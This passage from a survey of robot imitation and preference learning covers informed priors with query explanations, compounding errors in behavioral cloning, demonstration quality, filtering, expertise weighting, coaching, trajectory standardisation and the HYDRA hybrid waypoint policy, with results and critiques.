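*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker and colleagues, October 2026) keeps the sorting but replaces the extra demonstrations with comparisons. The robot first summarises the belief from the demonstrations as a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, with an average and a spread for each weight. It then edits this summary to produce an "informed prior".

| Group | Average weight | Certainty |
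|---|---|---|
| Well taught | Kept from the demonstrations | Kept from the demonstrations |
| Underspecified | Reset to zero | None, so all values are equally likely |
| Irrelevant | Set to zero | High, depending on the language model's confidence |

If the weights are uncorrelated, the informed prior is:

belief in w ∝ exp(−½ × [λ₁(w₁ − m₁)² + … + λₖ(wₖ − mₖ)²])

Here m is the average for each weight and λ is its precision, one divided by the square of the spread. For an underspecified feature, λ is zero, so its term disappears and the demonstrations no longer affect that weight. The length of w still cannot exceed 1.

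For an irrelevant feature, λ is the median precision of the well-taught features multiplied by the share of ten language-model votes that called the feature irrelevant. If the well-taught weights have a typical spread of 0.1, their precision is 100. A feature that nine of the ten votes called irrelevant then gets a precision of 90 and a spread of about 0.105. The robot's estimate that this weight is close to zero is therefore nearly as certain as its estimates of the weights it learned from good teaching.

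The robot then chooses queries by information gain as usual. This leads it to ask about the laptop without a special rule, because most of its uncertainty is now about the laptop.

### Telling the teacher what to look at

The second part of the method is a sentence shown with the queries. It tells the teacher what the robot is uncertain about, such as the distance to the laptop, and asks them to focus on it. This responds to the difficulty that the participant in the DemPref study raised.

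The robot also changes its choice model to match, using an attention coefficient β for each feature:

P(teacher picks A) = exp(Σ βᵢwᵢΦᵢ(A)) / [exp(Σ βᵢwᵢΦᵢ(A)) + exp(Σ βᵢwᵢΦᵢ(B))]

Without the sentence, all the coefficients are equal. With it, the coefficients are zero for every feature except the underspecified ones. Suppose route A passes farther from the laptop than route B but tilts the mug more. A teacher who weighs everything might pick B because of the tilt, and the robot would learn little about the laptop. A teacher who follows the sentence picks A, and the robot attributes the choice entirely to the laptop. But if the teacher ignores the sentence and picks B because of the tilt, the robot will wrongly conclude that they want the mug closer to the laptop.

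### Results with simulated teachers

Merker and colleagues tested the method on the mug task and on a similar one in which an arm carries a sharp utensil past a stove, a person and an overhead rack. Both scenes also contained four irrelevant objects. Simulated teachers gave ten demonstrations while ignoring one or two of the four relevant features, which gave 20 combinations of ignored features across the two scenes. The researchers measured the true reward of the 20 test trajectories that the robot rated highest.

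Averaged over the combinations, the informed prior did 13.0% better after five queries and 11.3% better after ten than the standard method, which also uses information gain but starts from the unedited belief. The largest advantage was 30.8%, after four queries in the stove scene, when the teacher had ignored both the distance from the person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

Comparisons with other versions of the method help explain the gain. Summarising the belief as a Gaussian without editing it did worse than the standard method, so the benefit came from the edits. Setting only the irrelevant weights near zero helped, but less than the full method. The researchers also tried leaving the belief unedited and choosing the queries that would reveal most about the underspecified features. The robot learned more slowly this way than with the informed prior, which suggests that asking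 about the right feature is not enough if the robot starts out confidently wrong about it.

These tests suited the method because the simulated teachers ignored some features completely and attended reliably to the others, as the sorting assumes. Real people probably don't divide features so clearly, and their attention may shift during a demonstration.

The researchers also tested some of the learned behaviour on a real robot arm, which carried a knife through a kitchen with a stove and a stand-in for a cat. When the demonstrations had neglected the cat or the stove, the standard method still brought the knife closer to that object after ten queries, while the informed prior kept it clear of both. When the neglected feature was whether the knife pointed at the cat, the two methods did about equally well, partly because the available trajectories included many different knife angles to compare.

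### Results with people

Twelve participants, averaging 24 years old, then answered queries about the mug task on a screen. Each participant used both the standard and the informed prior, with and without the explanatory sentence. In each of these four conditions, they answered ten queries for each of two tasks. The laptop was underspecified at the start of one task, and the person was underspecified at the start of the other. Participants were assigned the preference they had to teach.

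The informed prior and the explanation each improved the learned reward significantly over the standard method, and using both improved it most. Their separate effects did not differ significantly. The explanation also made the queries easier to answer (p = 0.002) and their purpose easier to understand (p = 0.026). It did not significantly change whether people felt the queries covered the important parts of the task.

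The table shows the average workload on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prior | 24.7 | 17.6 |
| Informed prior | 25.1 | 17.2 |

The explanation reduced the workload, but the informed prior did not affect it, which makes sense because the prior changes which pairs people see, not what they have to think about when choosing. Participants did not significantly prefer any of the four combinations. Some liked knowing what to focus on, while others wanted to balance the features themselves or were unsure how much the named feature should count.

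As described earlier, answering queries with explanations took much less physical effort than guiding the arm by hand, but overall workload did not drop significantly. That comparison leaves out part of the work of teaching, because the people who answered queries gave no demonstrations, and a real teacher would have to do both.

### When explanations and sorting go wrong

Explanations can stop the robot from learning how to balance features. In the simulations with one underspecified feature, the versions with explanations improved over the first few queries and then got worse. Each answer provided evidence about the laptop but none about how much it matters compared with, say, spilling the coffee. As the teacher kept choosing the wider route, the estimated weight on the laptop grew. Because the weight vector can have a length of at most 1, the other weights had to shrink. If all four features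 matter equally, each weight should be 0.5, which gives the three other than the laptop's a combined length of 0.87. If the laptop's weight rises to 0.9, their combined length can be at most 0.44.

With the standard prior, simulated teachers who received explanations eventually did worse than those who did not, even though explanations helped the real participants. A likely reason is that simulated teachers already weigh every feature correctly without an explanation, so narrowing their attention only removes information. Real people find it hard to weigh four features at once and may gain more from the focus than they lose. The study stopped at ten queries per task, so it doesn't show whether explanations would eventually make people do worse too. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the explanation to more features as the robot learns, but it is unclear how soon to do this and whether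 changing instructions would confuse people.

Sorting errors also reduce performance. If the robot wrongly treats a well-taught feature as underspecified, it discards a good estimate and has to recover it through questions. This happened with height above the table in some simulations, and the robot initially performed worse than a version that knew the correct sorting. The opposite mistake could be harder to fix. If the robot wrongly treats a neglected feature as well taught, it keeps the misleading estimate, and explanations about other features cannot correct it. The robot does not revise the sorting as answers come in.

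Neither user study tested how often such mistakes happen with real teachers. In both, the researchers told the robot which feature was underspecified, and in the October study the initial demonstrations came from a simulated teacher. The results show that people can help repair a known gap in a robot's knowledge. No one has yet tested whether a robot can find the gap in demonstrations from an inexperienced person, who may be inconsistent even about the features they care about.

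## Why inconsistent demonstrations make copied behaviour fail

The questions described so far help a robot estimate what its teacher wants. Behavioral cloning skips that estimate and copies the teacher's actions, including hesitations. Even a policy that reproduces the demonstrations almost perfectly can fail when the robot runs it, and inconsistent teaching makes such failures more likely.

### How small errors compound

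Suppose that in every demonstration, the person keeps the mug 30 centimetres from the laptop while carrying it past. The trained policy makes a small error and lets the mug drift to 28 centimetres. No demonstration covers that position, so the next action is partly a guess and its error is larger. A few steps later the mug is 20 centimetres from the laptop, where the policy has no relevant data. Researchers call this drift into unfamiliar states distribution shift. An image classifier's errors don't build up this way, because a mistake on one photo doesn't change the next photo.

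*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if a policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states the teacher visited, its expected number of mistakes over T steps can be as high as T²ε. If mistakes did not affect later steps, the expected number would be only Tε.

For example, let ε be 0.001 and suppose that after one mistake the arm gets every later step wrong. A run of 30 steps then has about 0.5 wrong steps on average, and a run of 150 steps has about 11, which is more than 20 times as many in a run only five times as long. In most tasks mistakes do less damage, but Ross and colleagues note that some tasks do behave this way, so no better guarantee for plain copying can hold across all tasks.

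Their remedy, DAgger, collects data in the states the policy actually reaches:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations.
2. Let it run, and record the states it visits.
3. Have the expert give the right action for each of those states.
4. Add these answers to the data, retrain, and repeat.

Under certain conditions, mistakes then grow only in proportion to T. Ross and colleagues showed that the method worked on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where a planning program supplied the correct actions. It is less suitable for a beginner teaching a robot arm, because people cannot look at a motionless arm and name the right motor command. Letting the teacher and the policy take turns at the controls avoids that problem, but Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, point out that random switching feels unnatural and makes the person's control noisier. They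 instead study what makes demonstrations easy or hard to copy.

### What makes demonstrations easy to copy

Belkhale and colleagues judge a dataset by its result: the closer the trained policy stays to the states the teacher visited, the better the data. This makes quality depend on the learning algorithm and the amount of data as well as on the teacher. They identify two properties that matter:

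- **Action divergence** is the mismatch between the policy's actions and the teacher's in a given state.
- **Transition diversity** is the variety of next states that can follow the same action in the same state, for example because the motors are imprecise.

Their main result limits the distribution shift over a run of H steps:

distribution shift ≤ (1/H) × [H × d₀ + (H − 1) × d₁ + … + 1 × d_(H−1)]

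Here d₀ is the action divergence at the first step, d₁ at the second, and so on. Both sides use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is zero when they are identical. The proof shows that the gap between the policy's states and the teacher's at any step is at most the sum of all the earlier mismatches. Each mismatch therefore counts at every later step, so the formula weights it by the time remaining.

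If the mismatch is the same at every step, the bound simplifies to d × (H + 1) / 2. With d = 0.01, it is about 0.76 over 150 steps and 0.16 over 30. A standard inequality then implies that the share of time the policy spends in any group of states can differ from the teacher's by at most 61 percentage points over 150 steps and 28 percentage points over 30 steps. This tighter bound over fewer steps is the main theoretical argument for policies that make fewer decisions.

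This is only an upper bound, so the real drift may be far smaller. Cutting a run from 150 decisions to 30 may also make each decision harder to get right, which would raise d. The demonstrations alone are not enough to calculate the bound, because it depends on the mismatch in the states the policy reaches, while training reduces the mismatch only in the states the teacher reached.

Inconsistent teaching directly increases the mismatch. If a teacher goes left around the laptop half the time and right the other half, a policy that predicts a single action learns the average and heads straight for the laptop. A policy that can represent several alternatives avoids this. When Mandlekar and colleagues replaced this kind of policy with a single-action one, success on data from several people fell. On a task where two arms pass a hammer, the relative drop was 58%. But even a flexible policy needs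 enough examples of each alternative, and most states appear only a few times in the data. Belkhale and colleagues therefore recommend action consistency, meaning that the teacher does similar things in similar states.

### Why more variety is not always better

Much earlier research tried to make demonstrations cover as many different states as possible. To test this approach, Belkhale and colleagues wrote scripts to do two simulated tasks, moving a point around an obstacle and fitting a square nut over a peg. They then added random noise to either the environment or the script's actions. Noise in the environment pushes the arm off its path, and the recording shows the script's correct response. Noise in the actions can take the arm to much the same states, but the recorded actions are wrong.

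The table compares the two at noise levels that produced a similar spread of states. During these tests, the environment had little noise.

| Task | Demonstrations | Success, noise in the environment | Success, noise in the actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 1,000 | 100% | 87% |
| Obstacle | 10 | 100% | 88% |
| Nut | 200 | 68% | 62% |
| Nut | 50 | 70% | 58% |

The results for the nut varied a lot between datasets, so the six-point gap could be due to chance. The difference was clearer when the environment was also noisy during the test. With 50 demonstrations, success was then 70% after training with noise in the environment and 49% after training with noise in the actions.

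Noisy actions were not always harmful. With 200 demonstrations of the nut task, a moderate amount of action noise gave 81% success, more than any level of environment noise did in the same quiet test. The noise averaged zero, so a policy with enough examples could recover the correct action and benefit from seeing more states. With 50 demonstrations, the same amount of noise gave only 61%. A household teacher will rarely give even 50, so noisy actions are likely to reduce a household robot's success more than that of a laboratory robot trained on a large dataset.

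Variety from the environment also stops helping at some point. As its noise increased over five levels, success with 200 demonstrations of the nut task went from 56% to 70%, 68%, 47% and 31%. Belkhale and colleagues attribute the decline to thin coverage. Suppose N demonstrations pass through the same state, the noise has standard deviation σ, and the policy can cope with a new state if each of its d coordinates is within ε of those in some recorded state. The probability that it can cope with the next state is then:

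1 − (1 − erf(ε / 2σ)^d)^N

where erf is the error function from statistics. For a state with six coordinates, 100 demonstrations and a tolerance equal to the noise, the probability is 87%. If the noise doubles, it falls to 4%. Real policies probably generalise better than this model assumes, but it shows how quickly a fixed number of demonstrations can become too sparse.

### Results with human demonstrators

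People's errors are messier than random noise. Belkhale and colleagues also trained policies on human demonstrations collected by Mandlekar and colleagues. Six people had used smartphones to control simulated arms over the internet. Each gave 50 demonstrations per task, and Mandlekar's team grouped the six by proficiency into pairs labelled "better", "okay" and "worse". One experienced operator provided a separate set of 200.

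| | Experienced operator | "Better" pair | "Okay" pair | "Worse" pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 200 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Success, nut | 58% | 36% | 12% | 2% |
| Success, can | 96% | 56% | 40% | 22% |
| Steps per demonstration, nut | 150 | 190 | 250 | 350 |
| Action variance, nut | 0.073 | 0.062 | 0.099 | 0.061 |
| Action variance, can | 0.051 | 0.066 | 0.079 | 0.063 |

The experienced operator provided twice as much data as each pair, which probably explains part of the first drop. The three pairs are easier to compare, and success on the nut task still fell from 36% to 2% across them. Length may account for some of this, because the bound would be almost twice as high for 350 steps as for 190 if the mismatch per step were the same. With only two people in each pair, personal habits could also matter.

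How much poor data lowers success also depends on the policy. Mandlekar and colleagues got higher success rates from the same data, including the 22% already mentioned for plain behavioral cloning on the "worse" nut demonstrations, perhaps partly because they reported the best result reached at any point in training. They also tested a policy with memory, which bases each action on the recent past as well as the present. On the can task, it succeeded 99% of the time with the "better" data and 92% with the "worse" data, a gap of only 7 points. The gap remained large on the nut task, at 66% against 39%. Poor demonstrations can even help some policies. Adding the 100 "worse" nut demonstrations to the 100 "better" ones raised the success rate of the policy with memory from 66% to 73%, though it lowered the plain policy's from 59% to 47%.

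Action variance is a simple way to estimate inconsistency. For each recorded state, it measures how much the actions in nearby states differ. It is highest for the "okay" pair on both tasks, as one might expect, but it fails to identify the "worse" pair as inconsistent, and their variance on the nut task is the lowest. Belkhale and colleagues noticed that these demonstrators grasped different parts of the nut instead of its handle. They suspect that a measure based on single steps cannot detect this kind of inconsistency, because the inconsistency mainly affects what happens later. Slow demonstrators may also give smaller commands, which would lower the variance further.

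*Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (Bedi, 2026) supports this explanation with an experiment in which 40% of a set of simulated pick-and-place recordings were deliberately damaged. In one version, wobbles, detours and early endings reduced success from 72% with clean data to 55%. In the other, the gripper opened too early and dropped the object, which reduced success from 63% to 36%. A wrong action at a decisive moment does not average out as wobbles do. Scores based only on the actions were little or no better than chance at finding the early releases, and a smoothness score tended to rate those recordings above the clean ones.

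A score that compared the arm's whole path with similar recordings detected most of the early releases, but filtering with it raised success only to 48%. The simulator was simple, each result came from three training runs, and Bedi chose the early release partly because it would be hard to see in the actions. The exact figures matter less than the general point that a recording's clumsiness does not always indicate whether it is harmful.

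### Discarding poor demonstrations

Filtering is still the simplest remedy, and it has some of the best evidence from real beginners. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* ranks recordings by the total power in the frequency spectrum of the gripper's position, on the reasoning that jerky corrections add high frequencies. Fifteen lay users had demonstrated the can task in simulation. Removing the worst half of their recordings raised success from 31% to 86% for a policy that received the simulator's exact state, and from 5% to 21% for one that used images.

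In the study with five older adults, each person gave 15 to 20 demonstrations of opening a microwave. The researchers used these to adapt a large pretrained policy. Average success rose from 15% with all the demonstrations to 38% after the researchers removed 40% of them. Success improved for all five people, though each figure comes from only 20 trials.

Why the filter works is less clear. The score adds up the power at every frequency. By Parseval's theorem, that total depends only on the length of the recording and the gripper's distance from the origin, so it does not separate wobbles from smooth movement. The filter may therefore work mainly by removing long demonstrations, which would still be useful, since beginners who struggle take longer.

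*Learning from the Best* (2026) measures smoothness more directly and combines it with a score for the shape of the path. It reports that the filtered data often matches or outperforms the full dataset with far fewer demonstrations. But a smooth demonstration can still end with a dropped mug, as Bedi's results suggest. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) estimates how much each demonstration influences the trained policy instead of judging how it looks, and reports success rates up to 30% higher on a real robot than with filters based on states and actions.

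### Weighting demonstrators by skill

Discarding a recording also discards whatever was good in it. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) keeps all the data but gives less weight to people who seem less skilled. Its method, ILEED, requires labels for who gave each demonstration, but not for how skilled they are. It learns the policy and each person's expertise level ρ, between 0 and 1, at the same time.

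The method assumes that everyone aims for the same ideal action μ and that less skilled people scatter more widely around it. If the ideal policy has variance σ², a person with expertise ρ has variance σ²/ρ. For an action a described by one number, and a policy with one preferred action, the training loss is:

loss = ρ(a − μ)² / (2σ²) − ½ log ρ + terms that do not depend on ρ

The first term multiplies a person's errors by their expertise, ρ. The second stops the method from discounting every error by rating everyone as incompetent. If someone typically strays 2σ from μ, the loss is lowest when ρ is 0.25, so their errors count a quarter as much as they would at ρ = 1.

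Beliaev and colleagues compared ILEED with the policy with memory on the nut demonstrations. Success was higher with ILEED, rising from 39% to 47% on the "worse" pair, from 45% to 53% on the "okay" pair and from 66% to 73% on the "better" pair. Across all seven combinations of the data, the average gain was 4.8 percentage points.

However, the largest gains came from pairs of people with similar skill. Mixtures of two pairs gained only three or four points, and the full set of six people gained nothing. This is odd, because the mixed data should have gained most if the benefit came from telling good demonstrators from bad ones. ILEED also treats poor skill as random scatter, so it cannot represent a consistent bad habit or a different but equally good style. In a home with one teacher, there is nobody to compare that person's single expertise level with. Letting expertise vary between states,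 which the method allows, might help there, but Beliaev and colleagues found that it did not improve performance on the nut task.

### Coaching people towards a compatible style

Two competent people can still be hard to copy together. One may reach across and then down for the nut, while another reaches down and then across. Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, measure whether a new demonstration fits with an existing policy. They train five copies of the policy on the original demonstrations. When the copies disagree about what to do in a state, the state is unfamiliar, and any new action there counts as compatible. When they agree, the score is:

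compatibility = 1 − min(squared error / λ, 1)

The squared error is the squared difference between the person's action and the policy's prediction, and λ is a threshold. With λ = 0.4, a squared error of 0.1 scores 0.75, and a squared error of 0.4 or more scores zero.

The researchers used this score to coach people while they taught. Each person first watched five examples in the original style. During the demonstration, a light showed green for compatible actions and red for incompatible ones. If more than 5% of the steps were completely incompatible, the system rejected the demonstration and showed the person the three worst stretches beside a matching example. The table gives the average success after adding each person's demonstrations to the original data.

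| Task | Original data only | Uncoached | Uncoached, then filtered | Coached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round nut, simulated (16 people) | 13.3% | 9.6% | 9.7% | 15.7% |
| Hammer in a drawer, simulated (4 people) | 24.7% | 20.8% | 22.0% | 31.8% |
| Fried egg onto a plate, real arm (4 people) | 60% | 30% | – | 85% |

Uncoached demonstrations made the policy worse on every task. On the real arm, the original demonstrator tilted the pan forwards, while some newcomers tilted it sideways. The resulting policy mixed the two and failed. Just five coached demonstrations from each person raised the success rate from 60% to 85%. Coaching also worked better than filtering the demonstrations afterwards, probably because filtering can remove conflicting actions but can't replace them with good ones.

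The evidence for coaching is thin, though. The experiment with the real arm had four participants, who always gave their uncoached demonstrations first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Coaching also depends on the original style being right. Gandhi and colleagues give the example of a robot that has learned to pour cereal before milk and would steer everyone towards doing the same. In a home, the newcomer's preference is often the one that should count.

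### Standardising the recordings

Engineers can remove some inconsistency from the data without changing the teacher's behaviour. Robots usually record 30 to 60 points a second, so a pause adds dozens of nearly identical states. Engineers often keep only every third point, which shortens the recorded pause but does not remove it.

Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robotic Imitation Learning via Trajectory Standardization*, propose choosing the points by how much happens between them. For two points in a recording, they define:

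information distance = λ_vel × straight-line distance + λ_acc × sum of accelerations in between

An algorithm then selects the points so that the information distance between neighbours is as close as possible to a target. The usual settings are λ_vel = 1, λ_acc = 0.01 and a target of 0.05. In steady motion, these keep a point about every 5 centimetres, if positions are in metres. Where the accelerations add up to 3, they contribute 0.03, so the next point comes after 2 centimetres. The method therefore removes most of the points recorded during a pause but keeps more detail where the arm slows down to grasp something.

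Yang and colleagues compared this method with keeping every third point on three real tasks: covering a cube with a cup, stacking cubes and pushing a T-shaped block. Average success rose from 47.8% to 71.8% with one policy and from 62.7% to 80.2% with another, even though both approaches kept a similar number of points. The acceleration weight matters a lot for delicate tasks. When they halved it, success at stacking fell from 72.2% to 45.8%, while success at covering the cube hardly changed. When they set it to zero, the method sometimes removed the grasp altogether. Someone has to tune this weight by hand for each task.

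Yang and colleagues also replaced 150 stacking demonstrations from one operator with 50 from each of three operators. Success was 22.2% with every third point and 45.8% with standardised recordings. They conclude that their method absorbs differences between operators, but the results only partly support this. Switching from one operator to three lowered success by 26.4 percentage points with either method. Standardising raised success by 23.6 points whether there was one operator or three, and the relative loss was smaller with standardised recordings only because success was higher to begin with. This makes sense, because resampling can even out speed and pauses but cannot remove differences in the routes people take.

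The retained points still come from the demonstrator's path, including any wobble in it. A waypoint controller can go further by replacing the demonstrator's commands along a stretch of the path with its own consistent ones.

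## How a hybrid action representation works: HYDRA

Making coffee with a robot arm involves two kinds of movement. The arm can carry a coffee pod across the counter along almost any clear path, as long as it arrives in the right place. Pushing the pod into the machine takes small, exact movements, and a slight error can ruin the attempt. *HYDRA* (Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh, 2023) gives a policy a separate output for each kind of movement, and the policy learns when to switch between them. In free space, the policy outputs a waypoint and a controller moves the arm there. Near contact, it outputs dense actions, one for every control step.

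The same three researchers wrote the analysis of data quality described in the previous section. HYDRA applies two lessons from that analysis by making fewer decisions and making the demonstrated actions more consistent.

Earlier policies that output only waypoints made few decisions, but they could not react quickly enough for tasks like inserting a pod. Other researchers had split demonstrations into stages fixed in advance, an approach and an interaction, and had the robot replay the recorded interaction. Belkhale and colleagues point out that replaying works poorly when the scene changes. HYDRA learns both parts, and the robot can switch between them at any time, as often as it needs to.

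### From button presses to labels

The training data start as ordinary demonstrations. The coffee task has six stages, from picking up the pod to pressing the start button, and includes putting a mug in place. A skilled operator demonstrated it by steering a real arm with a virtual-reality controller. While steering, the operator clicked a button on the side of the controller once to mark the arm's current pose as a waypoint, or held it down to mark a stretch of dense actions. The rest counted as movement through free space.

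These marks provide the mode labels, which identify each step for the policy as free-space movement or part of a dense phase. People can also add the labels afterwards by going through a recording frame by frame, as the researchers did for their simulated tasks, where the demonstrations already existed.

Suppose the robot records ten steps a second. The start of one coffee demonstration might then look like this:

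| Steps | What the operator does | Button | Mode label | Waypoint label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | Swings the arm over to the pod | Released | Free space | Pose at step 30 |
| 30 | Reaches a point above the pod | One click | Free space | Pose at step 40 |
| 31–39 | Lowers the gripper | Released | Free space | Pose at step 40 |
| 40–59 | Grasps the pod | Held | Dense | Next recorded pose |
| 60–89 | Carries the pod to the machine | Released | Free space | Pose at step 90 |
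| 90 onwards | Pushes the pod in | Held | Dense | Next recorded pose |

HYDRA labels every free-space step with the pose where that stretch of movement ends. The first 30 steps therefore share one target, even if the operator wandered on the way. The start of a hold also counts as a waypoint, so the operator doesn't need to click before grasping the pod. During a dense phase, the waypoint label is the next recorded pose.

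### Straightening the recorded actions

The next step is action relabelling. At each recorded pose in a free-space stretch, a program replaces the operator's action with the one the waypoint controller would take from there. The controller in the experiments moves in a straight line.

For example, suppose the waypoint is 30 centimetres to the right of the starting point, at the same height, and the operator moves the arm there in an upward arc. At one step the arm is 10 centimetres to the right of the starting point and 6 centimetres above it, and the operator is still moving it upwards. The waypoint is now 20 centimetres to the right of the arm and 6 centimetres below it, so a relabelled action of 1 centimetre moves the arm 0.96 centimetres to the right and 0.29 centimetres down.

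Relabelling changes only the recorded actions, not the poses or camera images, so the data still cover all the places the operator visited. The result resembles the earlier demonstrations with noise in the environment, where the arm is off its path but the recorded action corrects the error. Relabelling also removes conflicts between demonstrations, because two operators who pass through the same pose on the way to the same waypoint are now recorded as taking the same action there.

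Coaching people to move more consistently could have a similar effect on the actions, but the demonstrations would then cover fewer states. Relabelling the actions after the demonstrations are collected avoids this trade-off.

### Three outputs and one loss

HYDRA uses two networks. The first takes the current observation as input and outputs a waypoint. The second also has a memory of recent observations, and outputs a dense action and a mode. Belkhale and colleagues gave only the second network a memory because the right action and mode depend heavily on what has just happened, and the right waypoint less so. The waypoint is seven numbers, three for position and four for orientation. The dense action is also seven numbers, and the mode is one.

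Training adds up an error for each output:

loss = (1 − α) × action error + α × waypoint error + β × mode error

Each error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, so it is large when the network considers that label unlikely. The number β sets the weight of the mode error and was 0.01 for most tasks. The weight α depends on the mode label:

- in free space, α = 1 − γ
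- in a dense phase, α = γ

Setting γ = 0.5, which weights the waypoint and action errors equally throughout, worked best. With γ = 0.1, training favors whichever output the robot uses at the time, giving a weight of 0.9 to the waypoint error in free space and to the action error in a dense phase. On the simulated task of fitting a square nut over a peg, success rose from 80% to 90% as γ went from 0.1 to 0.5. On a harder task, hanging a tool on a frame, success stayed between 58% and 64% with no clear trend.

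Belkhale and colleagues suspect that equal weights help when the robot gets the mode wrong. If it mistakes free space for contact, it carries out a dense action, which it has learned from relabelled data to point towards the waypoint. If it mistakes contact for free space, it makes only a small movement before it can choose again, because it has learned to predict a waypoint one step away.

### What the robot does at each step

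When the robot runs the task, it repeats this loop ten times a second:

1. The networks predict a mode, a dense action and a waypoint.
2. If the robot has no current waypoint and the predicted mode is free space, it adopts the predicted waypoint.
3. If it has a waypoint, the controller measures the arm's pose and moves it towards the waypoint. The robot ignores the new predictions.
4. When the arm arrives, or after five seconds, the robot drops the waypoint.
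5. If it has no waypoint, it carries out the predicted dense action for one step.

A three-second reach for the pod therefore takes one decision about where to go, instead of 30 about how to move. The networks keep running during the reach only to update the memory. That memory may differ from anything in training, because the operator moved in an arc and the robot moves in a straight line, but the researchers saw no sign that this caused problems.

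A robot of this kind occasionally gets stuck switching between modes, repeatedly taking a dense action and then choosing a waypoint that brings it back to where it was. More often the switching was useful. After failing a dense phase, the real arm would return to a familiar waypoint and try again, although nobody had programmed it to.

### Why straightened actions don't push the robot off course

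Relabelling would cause problems if a robot learned from the relabelled data by plain behavioral cloning. The operator carried the pod in an arc, but the new actions point straight at the waypoint. A policy that copied them would leave the arc almost at once, causing the distribution shift that relabelling was supposed to reduce.

HYDRA's arm also leaves the arc, but it does so under the control of the same controller that produced the relabelled actions, not the policy. This controller needs only the current pose and the waypoint, so it works equally well on and off the operator's path. The policy takes over again at the waypoint, in the kind of state that the demonstrations covered. The robot uses the relabelled actions only when it mispredicts the mode.

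Wobbles, pauses and detours in free space therefore mostly don't matter. Two demonstrations that reach the same pose by different routes have the same waypoint label, and the robot follows neither route. If the operator stopped to think halfway, the recording contains many copies of one state, but none of them trains the robot to stand still. Making fewer decisions also tightens the bound on compounding errors.

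The end of each stretch still matters, though, because the network learns from conflicting waypoints if the operator clicks above the pod in one demonstration and beside it in the next. A wrong waypoint can also do more damage than a wrong dense action, because the robot keeps moving towards it for up to five seconds before it can change course.

### Results in 2023

Belkhale and colleagues tested HYDRA on three simulated and four real tasks. The main baseline was behavioral cloning with memory, which had done well on mixed-quality data in earlier work. On two tasks they also compared HYDRA with VIOLA, a policy that first picks out likely objects in the image and uses a much larger network.

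| Task | HYDRA | Cloning with memory | VIOLA | Trials per policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square nut onto a peg, simulated | 90% | 84% | – | 50 |
| Tool hanging, simulated | 63% | 29% | – | 50 |
| Kitchen, simulated | 87% | 52% | 78% | 50 |
| Peg insertion, real arm | 41% | 0% | – | 32 |
| Coffee, real arm | 80% | 20% | 20% | 10 |
| Toast, real arm | 20% | 0% | – | 10 |

In simulation, the researchers trained each method three times and averaged the results. In the remaining real task, the arm put away a spoon, a plate and a mug, and the last stage was hanging up the mug. HYDRA led by 40 percentage points before that stage and by 20 points after it.

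The abstract describes this as a 30–40% improvement. Over the seven tasks, HYDRA's average lead over cloning with memory was about 31 percentage points, but it ranged from 6 points on the nut task to 60 on the coffee task. The conference paper and the preprint report the same success rates. Each is also slightly inconsistent about the amount of data, giving both 50 and 75 demonstrations for the peg task and both 100 and 80 for the toast task.

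In the coffee task, the result that has attracted the most attention, HYDRA succeeded in eight of ten trials and each baseline in two of ten. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 49% to 94% for HYDRA and 6% to 51% for each baseline. HYDRA was very probably better, but its 60-point lead could plausibly have been half as large.

The toast result is much weaker. HYDRA succeeded in two of ten trials and the baseline in none, a difference that could easily be luck. Most of HYDRA's failures came late in the task. It got through six of the seven stages in half of its trials, compared with one in ten for the baseline, but then often failed to turn the toaster's dial. The gap after six stages could also be due to chance. The peg task provides the best evidence from the real arm, with 13 successes in 32 trials for HYDRA and none for the baseline.

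The simulated figures come from more trials, but they are probably somewhat too high for every method. Success varied a lot between saved versions of the same policy, so the researchers tested the versions from the same 50 starting positions and reported the best result. The 6-point lead on the nut may be due to chance, but the leads over cloning with memory on the other two tasks are too large for that. HYDRA's advantage on the nut grew as the researchers cut the demonstrations from 200 to 100 and then 50. This is promising for household robots, whose owners will give few demonstrations.

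The setup also made the coffee task easier. Sundaresan, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *What's the Move?*, note that the original machine hardly changed position between demonstrations, and that the pod and mug stood on a shelf where the arm could pick them up easily. They repeated the task with 60 demonstrations instead of 100 and varied the position and orientation of all three objects. They also gave HYDRA a stronger dense network, a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from random ones. HYDRA still did worse than a diffusion policy on its own, on coffee and two other real tasks. They mainly blame inaccurate waypoints, because HYDRA predicts a pose directly from images, which gets harder when the objects' positions vary more.

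This is consistent with the 2023 results but limits when they apply. Handing a movement to a controller helps only if the robot can tell where the movement should end.

### Which part does the work

HYDRA combines several changes, and the researchers removed them one at a time to see which ones mattered. The table shows the results for the nut task.

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Full HYDRA | 90% |
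| Without action relabelling | About 82% |
| Without the waypoint controller at test time | 58% |
| Waypoints only, placed using the mode labels | 0% |
| Waypoints only, one, two or five steps ahead | 0–2% |
| Cloning with memory, for comparison | 84% |

Removing the relabelling lowered success by 8 points on the nut task and by 7 on tool hanging, modest drops that may be partly due to chance. Relabelling made little difference with only 50 nut demonstrations, perhaps because such a small set seldom contains two different actions for the same state. It also made little difference on the kitchen task, where the demonstrations were already cleaner.

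Without relabelling, HYDRA still reached about 56% on tool hanging, nearly twice the baseline's 29%, so most of its advantage on that task came from something other than relabelling. On the nut task, HYDRA without relabelling did no better than the baseline.

Removing the controller made a bigger difference. The policy had the same training but chose a new waypoint at every step, and the arm moved only one step towards it. Success fell from 90% to 58%, well below ordinary cloning with memory. Straightened actions and a hybrid output are therefore not enough, and may even do harm, if the policy stays in control throughout. This fits the explanation above, that when the arm leaves the operator's arc, the policy has to act in places the demonstrations did not cover. The controller avoids this by committing to a waypoint and ignoring the policy until the arm arrives.

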